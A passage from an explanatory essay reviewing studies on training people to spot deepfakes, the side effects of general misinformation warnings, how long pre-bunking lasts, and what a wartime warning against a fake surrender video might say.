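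Training can also help people spot AI-generated images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of training with 1,200 Americans: written tips, illustrated tips, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Participants then tried to tell five real images from ten AI-generated ones. The best training raised accuracy on the fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real images. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun describes a study in which written information and games both helped people spot political deepfakes in video and audio.

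The tips in the image experiment covered missing or extra fingers, overly smooth skin, and impossible shadows. Many of the test images came from older generators that often made these mistakes. Looking for such signs also misled people who examined the genuine videos of Netanyahu. Practice with feedback can at least be updated with new examples as generators change.

### What a general warning does

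The third kind of message is the easiest to write and has the worst results. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a short notice saying that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not say that the video below it was fake.

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group also saw the notice. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was fake, from −3 to 3. The notice raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video, so it made people more suspicious without making them better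 at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the notice raised the share who agreed that the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who later said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

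The notice probably had a stronger effect because it appeared directly above the video. Someone who hears about deepfakes on the evening news may have forgotten about them by the next evening.

The invented signal-detection figures used earlier show why such doubt is harmful. Suppose a general warning has the same effect as the more sceptical crisis in that example. Belief in false reports would fall from 30% to 15%, but belief in true ones would also fall, from 60% to 40%, and people would be no better at telling the two apart, with discernment still at about 0.78.

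Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. If someone sees 100 reports and ten are false, the warning saves them from believing 1.5 false reports and makes them reject 18 more true ones. The warning is then worth giving only if believing a false report does more than 12 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If half of the reports are false, that threshold falls to about 1.3 times. A general warning therefore makes more sense for an anonymous channel full of fakes than for the news as a whole.

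Suppose one of the ten false reports is a fake surrender, and the government warns only about that one. If the warning cuts the chance that people believe the fake from 30% to 5%, it prevents an average of only 0.25 false beliefs. But it doesn't stop people believing any true reports, as long as no real surrender takes place, and it may stop the fake that would have done the most damage.

Other common measures can add to doubt. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of other claims from 1 to 4.

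In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks improved discernment there, and in Poland one version of the news coverage worsened discernment. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. Officials who repeatedly tell the public that enemy fakes are widespread should probably worry about the Polish result.

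### How long the effect lasts

When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, all the effects, including the harmful ones, had disappeared. The effects of more intensive pre-bunking last longer. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants.

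| Form of pre-bunking | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, could be chance | No clear effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not given | 0.23 |

The figures are in standard deviations, but they measure something different in each row, so only the decline can be compared across rows. The text refuted a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagreed about the cause of climate change. The result for the video is less certain than it looks, because Maertens and colleagues also write that the effects of videos stopped being statistically significant within the first two weeks.

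The text is the closest match to Ukraine's warning because it prepared people for one specific falsehood. About half of its effect remained after eight days, and somewhat more than a third after 29. If Ukraine's warning faded at a similar rate, somewhat less than half of its effect remained when the fake appeared two weeks later. Ukraine gave more than one warning, however. Michigan Public reported on the day the fake appeared that officials had been warning of such videos for weeks.

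Repeating a warning helps if the repeat covers how the manipulation works. Maertens and colleagues gave some participants a second video after nine days. A version that explained the manipulation again raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44. A version that only reminded people of the threat left it at 0.26, about the same as no second video. What people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. This suggests that frequent government reminders of how dangerous the enemy's propaganda is will do little unless they also tell people what to expect and how to answer it.

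None of these experiments took place in a country at war. Mohamed recommends pre-bunking for Sudan, along with fact-checking and tip lines, based on interviews and other research rather than a trial there. People under fire may remember a warning better because their lives depend on it, or worse because they are exhausted.

### What to put in a wartime warning

A warning based on this evidence might read as follows:

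> The enemy may release a fake video in which the president orders our troops to surrender. It may look and sound real. Do not act on it or pass it on. Soldiers should follow the orders they have until their own commanders change them. If the president has a decision to announce, national radio will read it out on the hour, and every town hall will post the same text on its door. This does not apply to air-raid alerts. If you hear one, take shelter at once.

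The warning names one false claim, so it gives people little reason to doubt other videos. It leaves out advice about fingers, lips or shadows, because such advice goes out of date and makes people suspicious of genuine recordings. It also includes instructions for what to do while they wait, which matters more than being able to identify the fake. It mentions air-raid alerts because people should respond to them even when in doubt.

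Ukraine's message of 2 March, at least as the press quoted it, did not tell people where to confirm a statement. If a warning names such a place, the government can still announce a genuine ceasefire, which the Swedish and Taiwanese wording makes difficult. A newsreader can read out the decision, so the president does not have to reveal his location.

At least one route has to work without the internet. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, notes that Taiwan's handbook tells citizens to prepare for damage to undersea cables and for cyberattacks that cause "digital paralysis". An enemy able to cut those connections could do so just before releasing the fake. Hackers can also take over a radio station, as they did in Russia in June 2023, so people need to compare the broadcast with the notice on the town hall door before they evacuate or lay down their weapons.
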